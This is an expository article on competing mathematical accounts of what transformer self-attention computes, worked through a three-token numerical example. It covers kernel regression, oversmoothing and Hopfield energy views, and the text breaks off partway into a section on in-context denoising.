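# What self-attention computes: the competing mathematical accounts, and why transformer representations remain hard to interpret

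## What a self-attention layer computes, and what counts as an explanation of it

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into tokens, such as parts of words in a text or patches of an image. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Self-attention is the step in each layer that passes information between the vectors of different tokens, while every other step handles one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The architecture now underlies nearly all large language models, including Claude and Gemini.

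The formula for self-attention fits on one line, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can compute every quantity in it. Explaining what the computation does is harder. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in the graduate textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, write that there is "no comprehensive theory yet" of how depth, heads and the other parts of a transformer jointly determine what it can do. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, agree that engineering is far ahead of understanding. This gap matters most to people who want to interpret the vectors inside a trained model, because what they can conclude from a vector depends on what kind of quantity it is.

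### The formula

Each token enters the layer as a vector x. Three matrices turn it into three further vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. Queries and keys share a length, d; values may have another. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, do the same with the keys and values to get K and V, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Each dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Long vectors would then produce large scores, which push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal about how to adjust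 the weights.

Softmax works along each row. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the row's total, which yields the attention weights: non-negative numbers that sum to one. Multiplying by V then averages the values with those weights. For a single token i, the same computation reads

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

For example, suppose d = 1 and a query of 1 attends to three tokens, with keys ln 4, ln 2 and 0 and values (7, 0), (0, 7) and (7, 7).

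| Token | Key | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 4 | ln 4 | 4 | 4/7 | (7, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 2 | 2/7 | (0, 7) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | (7, 7) | (1, 1) |

The last column adds up to the output, (5, 3). Plotted as points, the three values form a triangle, and (5, 3) lies inside it because an average with non-negative weights always lies within the region that the values enclose.

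The size of the query controls how sharply the weights concentrate. When it is 0, all three tokens get a weight of 1/3. When it is 10, the first token gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and the output is almost exactly (7, 0). Theorists often work with the extreme case, hard attention, in which a token takes only the value with the highest score. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that softmax attention can in general imitate hard attention if the query and key matrices are scaled up enough.

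### The rest of the layer

A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer on token vectors of length 512, and each head worked with queries, keys and values of length 64. They joined the eight results end to end and multiplied them by an output matrix, W_O, to produce a vector of length 512. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one can get the same vector by cutting W_O into eight blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, and their contributions add up. In the example, the head's block of W_O would still transform (5, 3) before it reached the token's vector.

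Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a token must not use information from later ones. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which turns their exponentials into 0. If the query in the example belonged to token 2, token 3 would get weight 0, the other weights would become 2/3 and 1/3, and the output would be (14/3, 7/3).

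Apart from the mask, attention doesn't depend on token order, so shuffling the rows of the table leaves the sum at (5, 3). Designers usually supply the order separately, for instance by adding a vector that encodes each token's position to that token's initial vector.

The attention layer adds the heads' output to the token's vector. Elhage and colleagues use the term "residual stream" for the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added to it so far. A feed-forward layer then computes W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂ for each token separately, using the same weights for every token, and adds the result to the stream. Normalization keeps the numbers in range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, while the models that Elhage and colleagues describe normalize at the start of each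 layer. A model stacks many of these pairs of layers (GPT-3 has 96) and converts the final vectors into a probability for every possible next token.

Current models mostly modify this recipe rather than abandon it. Of the 138 model cards in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, only one describes a model without self-attention. Four models rely mainly on the classic form, with separate keys and values for every head, while 96 use a family of mechanisms in which several heads typically share keys and values, and 36 use a family that compresses them. Other designs let each query attend to only some of the tokens, and most of these still apply softmax to the keys they select, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

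Linear attention departs further from the standard formula by dropping the softmax and compressing all past tokens into a memory of fixed size. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 36 linear layers and 12 softmax layers. The model keeps the softmax layers for exact recall across the whole text. A theory of the softmax formula covers only a quarter of the model's attention layers.

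### What the recipe leaves open

As a recipe, all this is complete. It still does not tell anyone what (5, 3) means.

The difficulty begins with the matrices, because the formula doesn't fix their entries. Training sets them through many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions. Textbooks tend to obscure this by giving the vectors intuitive roles. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes the query as what a position seeks and the key as what a position offers. This helps students remember which vector is which, but the formula guarantees only a dot product. If W_Q and W_K are zero, the layer still computes self-attention, even though every token weights all tokens equally and so seeks nothing in particular.

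Bandeira and colleagues give a better reason for having two matrices. Relevance between words is asymmetric, since "marsupial" suggests "mammal" much more strongly than the reverse, and a single matrix applied to both words could only produce symmetric scores. This explains why a designer would allow asymmetric scores, but it isn't evidence about what a given pair of trained matrices measures.

The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning. Doubling the query in the example and halving the keys changes nothing. Adding ln 5 to every key makes the exponentials 20, 10 and 5, which give the same weights as before. Elhage and colleagues show that the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and that a head's contribution depends on W_V and W_O only through theirs. They also show that, leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every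 matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. So a researcher who finds a 5 in the first coordinate has learned very little until they know what later layers do with that coordinate.

Vaswani and colleagues inspected the attention weights of their own models, saw heads whose patterns seemed to follow the structure of sentences, and suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". The weights give each value's exact share of the average, but they don't show what information the value contains or what happens to the average afterwards.

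*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper on interpretability research, holds that a good scientific explanation answers a why-question, and that explanations of a network's mechanism should be causal and falsifiable. The table above shows how three keys and three values became (5, 3), but it doesn't explain why this head gives the first token four times the weight of the third. An explanation has to go beyond the arithmetic and make a claim that could prove false, for instance by predicting how the output would shift if someone changed the input in a particular way.

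Its companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), summarizes the difficulty by saying that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." Although a network is a formal system whose equations are all known, researchers must still study it by experiment. Mathematics can establish what the formula allows, but researchers have to measure the trained network to find out which of those possibilities resulted from training.

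### Three strengths of claim

Accounts of attention differ in strength, and much confusion comes from reading a weak claim as a strong one. The weakest is a formula match, a claim that the attention formula can be rewritten as some known procedure, which algebra can settle. Bandeira and colleagues make such a claim when they observe that attention has the form of a kernel smoother, a statistical method that averages data points according to their similarity to a query.

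A possible-weights claim goes further and holds that some choice of weights makes attention carry out a particular procedure. Giving such weights is enough to prove the claim. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives weight matrices that make one layer of linear attention perform a step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data.

The strongest kind of claim, a trained-model claim, is that models trained in the ordinary way carry out the procedure. An example is the claim that a language model trained only to predict text runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Testing such a claim requires experiments on trained models. This division of claims draws heavily on *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), which separates a transformer's capacity to simulate gradient descent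 from what emerges in training.

A formula match does not by itself establish a stronger kind of explanation. Some matches require special conditions, such as tied weights, where the query, key and value matrices are equal or fixed functions of one another, and trained models need not meet these conditions. Other matches hold for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so they cannot by themselves explain what training achieved. Similarly, the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 sum to one, as probabilities do, but so do the proportions of any whole, so the sum alone does not show that the weights represent probabilities.

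Transformers can fail to learn a function even when weights that compute it exist. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, which transformers consistently fail to learn, as Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity. But Kövér and colleagues proved that, for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, once the input is long enough, there are strings for which no single flip changes the output. The settings that compute parity at every length therefore occupy zero volume in the space of all settings, and a random starting point will miss them.

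The theorem concerns random weights and very long inputs, so it does not prove that training must fail. It also applies to the trivial task of reporting the first bit, which transformers learn easily at moderate lengths. In experiments on parity, though, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that their models could not fit even the training data, which suggests that the obstacle is finding the right weights.

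Parity is not an isolated case. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can compute against the performance of small four-layer models on 19 tasks. One theory treats tokens as machines that exchange messages, and gives a method for converting any such scheme into a transformer, provided each machine can do unlimited computation on its own. This theory classed 17 of the tasks as easy, but the trained models learned only eight.

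Across all seven theories, predictions that a task is hard held up far better than predictions that it is easy. This is expected because an impossibility proof applies to every setting of the weights, including the one training finds. A construction shows only that one particular setting can do the task, and training may never reach it.

An impossibility proof applies only to models that meet its assumptions. Three of the seven theories assume hard attention, and all three imply that transformers can't compute majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. The trained models learned it anyway, and still performed it on strings eight times as long as any they had trained on. The task requires an average over all positions, which softmax attention can compute. Hard attention loses that average, much as it would return (7, 0) instead of (5, 3) in the example. Proofs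 about attention often simplify the formula by dropping the softmax or tying the weights, and such a simplification can lead them to understate or overstate what attention can compute.

A claim about trained models also holds only for the kind of model tested. Altabaa and colleagues gave most of the same tasks to five large pretrained language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None solved majority at 128 bits, but at least one could reliably tell whether a graph contained a given edge, a task the small models had failed to learn.

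Researchers have offered at least eight accounts of what self-attention computes. Some come from statistics and describe attention as kernel regression, Bayesian inference, or kernel principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. Two come from physics and describe it as retrieving a stored memory by reducing an energy function, or as the motion of interacting particles. Others describe it as a step of learning from the examples in the context, as compression of the tokens into a simpler arrangement, or as a set of heads that copy information from one position to another.

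## Attention as kernel regression

Kernel regression estimates an unknown function from examples without assuming a formula for it. To predict a house's price from its size, for instance, one can average the known prices of other houses, giving more weight to houses of similar size. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published this estimator in 1964. Given data points x_1, …, x_n with labels y_1, …, y_n, the Nadaraya–Watson estimate at a new point x is

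f(x) = Σ_j K(x, x_j) y_j / Σ_m K(x, x_m)

The kernel K is a non-negative function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2h²), which falls off with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth h. As h shrinks, the estimate approaches the label of the nearest point, and as h grows, it approaches the average of all the labels.

Softmax attention fits this template exactly. The query is x, the keys are the data points, the values are the labels, and the kernel is exp(q·k/√d). The denominator is then the sum that softmax divides by, and the estimate is the head's output. In the three-token example, the kernel gives 4, 2 and 1, and the weighted average of the values is again (5, 3).

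*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) states this reading in general form. It includes a rule for which keys a query may use, so it also covers the causal mask. Later work treats each attention layer as solving a small regression problem on the keys and values in its context, an approach *Local Linear Attention* (2025) calls test-time regression.

Attention matches the formula for kernel regression, but the match doesn't guarantee that nearby points have similar labels or that the labels are observations of something, both of which regression normally assumes.

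### A dot product is not a distance

A Gaussian kernel gives the most weight to the nearest key, while attention gives the most to the key with the largest dot product. In the example, where the query is 1, a Gaussian kernel with h = 1 ranks the tokens differently:

| Token | Key | Distance from query | Gaussian weight | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.571 |
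| 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.383 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.143 |

The gap grows as keys get longer. If the first key were 10, it would take more than 99.9% of the attention weight and almost none of the Gaussian weight.

Expanding the squared distance shows where the difference comes from. Since ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k,

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(−‖q − k‖²/2√d) × exp(‖q‖²/2√d) × exp(‖k‖²/2√d)

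The factor that contains only the query is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The last factor remains, so attention is Gaussian kernel regression in which each data point has an extra weight that grows with the length of its key. In the example, these extra weights are about 2.61, 1.27 and 1, enough to move the first token ahead of the second.

If all keys have the same length, the last factor cancels too and the two methods agree exactly. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives this for queries and keys of length 1 and obtains a bandwidth of d^(1/4), or about 2.8 for the 64-dimensional heads of the original transformer. That is very wide, since vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The largest attention weight could be at most 1.28 times the smallest, so a model with unit-length vectors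 needs further scaling to attend selectively.

Some models normalize their queries and keys, and *Local Linear Attention* notes that the match is exact for these models. Without normalization, W_K can stretch some directions more than others and produce keys of different lengths.

A deeper problem with distance is that it changes under the rescalings and shifts of queries and keys that leave attention unchanged. Adding ln 5 to every key in the example makes the third token the nearest to the query instead of the farthest. The distance from a query to a key therefore depends on how the model stores its computation, and the nearest key to the same query can differ between two models that behave identically.

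### Similarity without symmetry, labels without observations

Santos and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "kernel". In kernel regression, a kernel can be any suitable weighting function. In the theory behind support vector machines and Gaussian processes, it must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which makes it equivalent to a dot product of a single set of features. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that attention's kernel need not meet the stricter definition.

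Attention's kernel can fail to be symmetric and positive semi-definite in two ways. First, the query and key matrices are separate, so the score from "marsupial" to "mammal" can differ from the score in the other direction. Second, two tokens can each have a higher score with the other than with themselves, which positive semi-definiteness rules out. For example, if W_Q = 1 and W_K = −1, the kernel value is e between the tokens 1 and −1, but only 1/e between each token and itself. Such a head gives opposites more weight, so calling its scores "similarities" would be misleading.

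Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, extended kernel theory to cover such cases. They also proved that if wide enough two-layer networks compute the queries and keys, and d is large enough, the dot product can approximate any continuous function of two tokens. Real heads are more limited because they compute the queries and keys with a single matrix each. Still, the theorem suggests that knowing attention is a kernel method does little to help predict which tokens a head will treat as related.

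The analogy with regression is weaker for the labels than for the kernel. In ordinary regression, the labels are observed data, such as recorded house prices, and an estimate can be checked against the next sale. In attention, the values W_V x_j play the role of labels, but each head computes them from the same tokens as the keys, using a matrix that is also learned. There is therefore no independent correct value at the query to compare with the head's output. Ordinary self-attention also lets a token attend to itself, which in regression would mean using a point's own label to predict it.

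Training also shapes the similarity measure. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts Nadaraya–Watson regression, where similarity depends only on distances between inputs, with attention, which learns from the responses what should count as similar. This gives attention an advantage as a predictor, but the classical theory does not carry over directly because it studies a kernel chosen in advance.

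Memory Mosaics is a variant of the transformer built as kernel regression. As Santos and colleagues describe it, the same vector serves as query and key, all keys have length 1, and a token never attends to itself. Each stored value includes information from the following position, so a memory can estimate what comes next from what followed similar contexts. Santos and colleagues say this architecture implements the Nadaraya–Watson estimator explicitly, "unlike vanilla transformers".

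The kernel view has also been useful for designing attention mechanisms. Santos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with kernels that are zero beyond a certain radius and recovered several known forms of sparse attention, in which most tokens get a weight of exactly zero. In Memory Mosaics, these kernels performed competitively on language modeling.

### Tests on trained models

One way to test the kernel reading is to change the kernel and retrain. Tsai and colleagues did this for German–English translation, measured by BLEU (higher is better), and for next-word prediction, measured by perplexity (lower is better). They changed only the part of the kernel that compares content and kept the handling of position the same.

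| Kernel | BLEU, W_Q ≠ W_K | BLEU, W_Q = W_K | Perplexity, W_Q ≠ W_K | Perplexity, W_Q = W_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |

Training with a plain dot product, which can be negative, did not converge. The standard and Gaussian kernels performed about equally well, with or without symmetry. Wright and Gonzalez also found little difference between these two kernels in translation. Their sentiment-classification task was a poor test for comparing kernels, because a kernel proportional to distance, which favors the farthest keys, matched the standard one there but did much worse in translation.

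These experiments show that a transformer can learn to work with a true distance-based kernel, but because retraining lets every other matrix adapt to the replacement, they don't show that a standard transformer has learned such a kernel.

*Support-Conditioned Flow Matching Is Kernel Smoothing* (Smola, 2026) examined a finished model instead. IP-Adapter lets an image generator imitate a reference picture by attending to four tokens that describe it. For each head, Smola compared the actual attention weights with those a Gaussian kernel would give the same queries and keys. The two sets grew more alike as the generator removed noise from its image. At the last step, their average rank correlation was 0.89, and 56% of heads exceeded 0.9, up from 22% at the noisiest step.

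The two rankings use the same queries and keys, so they can differ only because of key length. A high correlation therefore means that differences in length rarely changed the order of four tokens. The comparison doesn't test whether the values act as labels. It also concerns attention from an image to a separate reference picture, and self-attention over thousands of tokens might behave differently.

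In another of Smola's experiments, the task was to generate new samples from a distribution, given a few examples, by gradually moving random noise toward the data. Smola proved that for a fixed set of examples, the exact rule for this movement is the textbook estimator, a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson average, which one specially built attention head can compute. Trained heads nevertheless departed from it. On points spread over spherical shells in eight dimensions, the cosine similarity between trained and Gaussian weights fell from 0.91 early in generation to 0.13 near the end. By then the Gaussian kernel put almost all its weight on one example, while the trained heads still averaged between about 6 and 48.

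The model could have used the textbook kernel, but here at least it did better by learning another. On 16-dimensional shells, the exact rule's error, measured as a squared discrepancy from the true distribution, was 10.9 times the trained model's. The exact rule fits only the examples at hand, whereas the model had learned from training on many related distributions what such distributions usually look like.

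### What follows from averaging

The kernel account's safest prediction is that a head's output stays within the convex hull of its values, the region they enclose. In the example, that region is the triangle, so the head can never produce (0, 0). Nadaraya–Watson regression likewise cannot predict a price above the highest in its data, however clear the upward trend.

This prediction holds for every kernel, so confirming it would not favor one over another. It also applies only before W_O transforms the output and the layer adds it to the residual stream, after which a token can move well outside the region its neighbors occupied.

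### Whether attention makes tokens alike

Repeated averaging tends to erase differences, as repeatedly blurring a photograph does. Researchers call the analogous effect in transformers oversmoothing, where token vectors grow so similar with depth that later layers can hardly distinguish them. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2021 about whether attention must cause it.

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies networks made only of attention layers, without feed-forward layers or residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. It proves that if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough, each layer roughly cubes the differences, because they enter through the queries, the keys and the values. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 would shrink to 0.001 after one layer and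 to a billionth after two.

The theorem does not apply to full transformers because they include the parts it leaves out. Dong and colleagues showed that with residual connections, infinitely many weight settings preserve the differences between tokens at any depth, though their simplest example sets all the values to zero, so attention has no effect. In their experiments on three architectures, pure attention collapsed quickly both before and after training, and residual connections did the most to prevent the collapse.

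Other researchers still found smoothing in complete models. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (2023) reports that tokens in DeiT, an image classifier, become nearly identical in the deeper layers.

With a residual connection, attention can make tokens either more or less alike relative to their size. If two tokens are the numbers 1 and 3, and each attends equally to itself and the other, attention computes an average of 2 for both. Replacing each token with this average would make them identical. Adding the average instead gives 3 and 5, which are still 2 apart but closer relative to their size. If the value and output matrices multiply the average by −½ before the layer adds it, the tokens become 0 and 2, and their difference is larger relative to their size than it was at the start.

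*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) proved a general version of this for a simplified transformer that repeats one layer with fixed attention weights. The result depends on the eigenvalues of the combined value and output matrix, which are the factors by which it scales its characteristic directions. The tokens converge to a common direction if all the eigenvalues are positive, but generally do not if all of them lie between −1 and 0.

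Trained models varied too. Several image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, became smoother with depth, but a small one trained on CIFAR100 images became less smooth, and a BERT language model fluctuated. The same paper found that in all seven unmodified models, the attention layers on average raised the cosine similarity between tokens, a measure of how closely their vectors point the same way. The CIFAR100 model avoided smoothing because its feed-forward layers lowered the similarity by 0.078, more than offsetting the 0.04 increase from attention.

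The newest measurements support the same conclusion. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) confirmed in theory that the value and output matrices can counteract mixing, even when every token attends equally to all earlier ones. They then measured four large language models, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. In a typical head, these matrices made tokens less similar, but attention's averaging more than offset this. Forcing the attention weights to be uniform raised similarity considerably further.

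About half of the heads met the theorem's condition under which more evenly spread attention must increase similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite. This may help explain attention sinks, in which many heads concentrate their weight on the first token, limiting mixing. However, Súkeník and colleagues scaled up each head's contribution to match the size of the token vectors, so their figures show the direction of the effect better than its size in a running model.

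Smoothing is not always harmful. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) built heads that output the difference between a token's own value and the attention-weighted average. The learned matrices can reverse the sign of this difference, so the heads can move each token toward the average as well as away from it. In image classifiers, the new heads made tokens more alike than ordinary heads did, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.45% to 82.73% with three such heads per layer. All patches of an image share one correct label, so making them more alike loses little that the classifier needs.

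Tokens in a text are usually followed by different words, so full collapse of their vectors would ruin prediction. Zhang and Papyan found a milder effect in language models of up to 1.45 billion parameters. The vectors within a text varied along fewer directions, while those that preceded different next words became easier to separate. Prediction improved slightly at every model size, and it improved most when all heads were of the new kind.

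## Attention as memory retrieval and energy minimization

In the memory account, the weighted average that attention computes is one step of a search, in which a query moves toward a pattern stored among the keys. Kernel regression treats the same average as an estimate. The memory account comes from the Hopfield network, a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982.

### A memory as a low point

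A Hopfield network has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and a memory (or pattern) is one setting of all of them. Each pair of units has a coupling, which is positive if they mostly agree across the stored patterns and negative if they mostly differ. An energy function assigns a number to every setting, and this number is low when pairs with positive couplings agree and pairs with negative couplings differ.

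Recall starts from a cue, such as a damaged copy of a pattern. The network updates one unit at a time and flips it only if that lowers the energy. Since there are finitely many settings, the process must stop at one where no single flip lowers the energy further. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a ball rolling downhill. In a simulation from *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026), a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns and recovered one perfectly from a copy with 28% of its units flipped.

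The proof that energy never rises requires symmetric couplings, meaning that any two units influence each other equally. Without symmetry, such an energy generally doesn't exist. Some energy minima also match no stored pattern. For example, a majority vote among three patterns can be stable, so Dehghani considers it too strong to say that energy minima are memories.

The classical network with N units can store only about 0.138N random patterns, or about 55 for 400 units. Later researchers raised this limit by using energy functions in which a close match to one pattern lowers the energy much more than a loose match to many.

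### From the energy to the attention formula

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this approach to vectors of ordinary numbers. Let the stored patterns x_1, …, x_N be the columns of a matrix X, and let ξ be the current state, a vector of the same length. The energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant

The first term falls as the state aligns with a pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates.

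To find the way downhill, take the gradient. Differentiating the logarithm divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which produces a softmax:

∇E(ξ) = ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ)

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from ξ. The two copies of ξ cancel, which leaves the update

ξ → X softmax(βXᵀξ)

Such a large step cannot overshoot here, though it could in general, because the first term of the energy is concave and so never rises above its tangent. Replacing that term with its tangent at the current state gives a bowl-shaped function whose minimum is exactly the updated state. The true energy equals this function at the current state and is never above it elsewhere, so moving to the minimum cannot raise the energy.

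The update becomes attention when the stored patterns are the keys, the state is the query, and β is 1/√d. It then returns the average of the keys, weighted by the ordinary attention weights. To obtain values, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix, M, so each token's value is M times its key. They note that a transformer replaces the product MW_K with a single free matrix, W_V.

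That last replacement changes what the formula can compute. In the three-token example, the third key is 0, so multiplying it by any matrix M gives 0 and cannot produce the third value, (7, 7). In a real head, the keys keep only part of the information in the token vectors, and the values can contain information that the keys have lost.

### One memory, several or all of them

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of energy minimum, depending on how well the patterns are separated. They define the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern.

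If no pattern stands apart from the others, the state settles near the average of them all. If a few patterns resemble one another but differ from the rest, it can settle into a metastable state near the average of that group. A well-separated pattern has its own energy minimum nearby, and a single update from a nearby query reaches it with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows.

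They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. But the guaranteed number is small for short vectors, only about seven in one of their examples with vectors of length 20, though the true capacity may be higher.

The example shows how retrieval can fail. Set the values equal to the keys, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and 0, and apply the update repeatedly with β = 1:

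| Starting query | After one step | After two | After three | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.907 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 1.386 | 1.080 | 1.010 | 0.987 |

The keys are so close together that the energy landscape has only one minimum, a mixture of all three keys that matches none of them. Repeated updates move every query toward that minimum. The query 10 retrieves the first key almost exactly after one step, but further steps move it toward the mixture.

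Raising β to 10 moves the low point to about 1.386, next to the first key, but the other two keys still have no low point nearby. The second key has a larger dot product with the first key than with itself, so even a query identical to the second key moves away from it. This happens because the keys differ in length, which is also why attention differed from Gaussian regression. The capacity theorem rules this out by assuming that all patterns have the same length.

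Retrieval is also never exact, because softmax gives every pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with functions that can give patterns zero weight, and proves that these functions can retrieve a well-separated pattern exactly in one step.

### What the BERT measurements showed

In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues used the three regimes to classify the heads of BERT, a language model that attends to text in both directions. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens that together held 90% of the attention weight, then took the median over many texts.

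| Tokens holding 90% of the weight | In a text of 512 tokens | Where such heads were common |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | More than 256 | First layers |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | Middle layers |
| 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| Up to 1/32 | 16 or fewer | Middle layers |

They concluded that most heads operate in metastable states, averaging over some of the tokens. Because many lower-layer heads averaged broadly, they proposed replacing them with heads that need less computation and whose weights depend only on position. They tracked a small BERT during training and saw many middle-layer heads narrow their attention after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. They left open whether the narrowing was useful or an artifact.

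These counts describe how concentrated the attention weights are, which is useful to know under any account of attention. They don't test whether a head moves toward an energy minimum, because counting doesn't require an energy function and a kernel regression with the same weights would give the same counts.

Later work on attention sinks makes narrow heads harder to interpret as well. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token would fall in the narrowest class, whether or not it uses anything stored there. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that sinks in the Llama 3.1 models seem to get stronger as the models get larger. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from three models and tested the models on exam questions. The deeper-layer heads with the strongest sinks tended to matter least.

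*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested what the weight on sinks does by spreading it evenly over a head's last 64 keys. In the layers tested, this did more damage than switching the head off. The paper concludes that weight on a sink "is not a read" and that a head that puts its weight there contributes nothing. A sharply focused head may therefore be idle rather than retrieving a memory.

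### Where a transformer departs from the model

The most serious difference is that attention uses values separate from its keys. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) claims that "every attention head implicitly minimizes" the Hopfield energy, but derives this for a head whose keys and values are the same vectors. Santos and colleagues more carefully limit the match to a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity and so leave the token vectors unchanged.

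Without such ties, the energy is no longer guaranteed to decrease. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) allow the matrix that compares the state with the memories to differ from the one that reads them out. They acknowledge that this violates the assumption behind the proof that energy decreases, much as asymmetric couplings do in the classical network.

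The energy landscape also depends on details that have no effect on an ordinary transformer. In the Hopfield version of the example, adding ln 5 to every key would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the update would move the query from 1 to about 2.600 instead of 0.990.

A Hopfield network keeps updating until it settles, and Krotov and colleagues note that it can take more steps on harder problems. A transformer layer takes one step, and the number of layers is fixed. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step is enough for well-separated patterns, but their theorem doesn't cover heads that average over several tokens, as they found most BERT heads do.

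The next layer also cannot simply supply the second step, because it has different matrices and computes new keys from tokens that have changed. The energy landscape for the query is therefore different at every layer. An energy for a whole transformer would have to cover the interactions among all the tokens as they change, which is the subject of the particle account.

Krotov and colleagues describe a transformer that does minimize an energy, the Energy Transformer. It applies the same block repeatedly and can fill in an image when half its patches are hidden. Its designers removed the separate value matrix and tied the two feed-forward matrices to guarantee that the energy falls. Standard transformers have neither restriction, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

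Masumura and Taki instead used the account to find something that attention lacks. In a more general Hopfield network, the memory units have their own states, and the attention formula follows only if those states respond instantly. Letting them respond gradually gives each layer a running average of the attention scores from earlier layers. This change lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 22.87 to 20.70, and that of a medium one from 20.85 to 19.61. Gains were smaller in a LLaMA-style model, and some small image classifiers got worse. The results support using Hopfield networks as a source of designs, but they don't show that ordinary attention minimizes an energy, because the improvement came from a part that ordinary attention doesn't have.

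### A task in which one step is best

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) offers an answer to the objection about steps. It identifies a task in which a single step is optimal and further steps can make the result worse.

A prompt in this task contains many clean tokens drawn from some distribution, followed by one more token from the same distribution with random noise added. The model must recover the clean version of that last token. The distribution changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the clean tokens. (The case in which every token is noisy belongs to the Bayesian account.)

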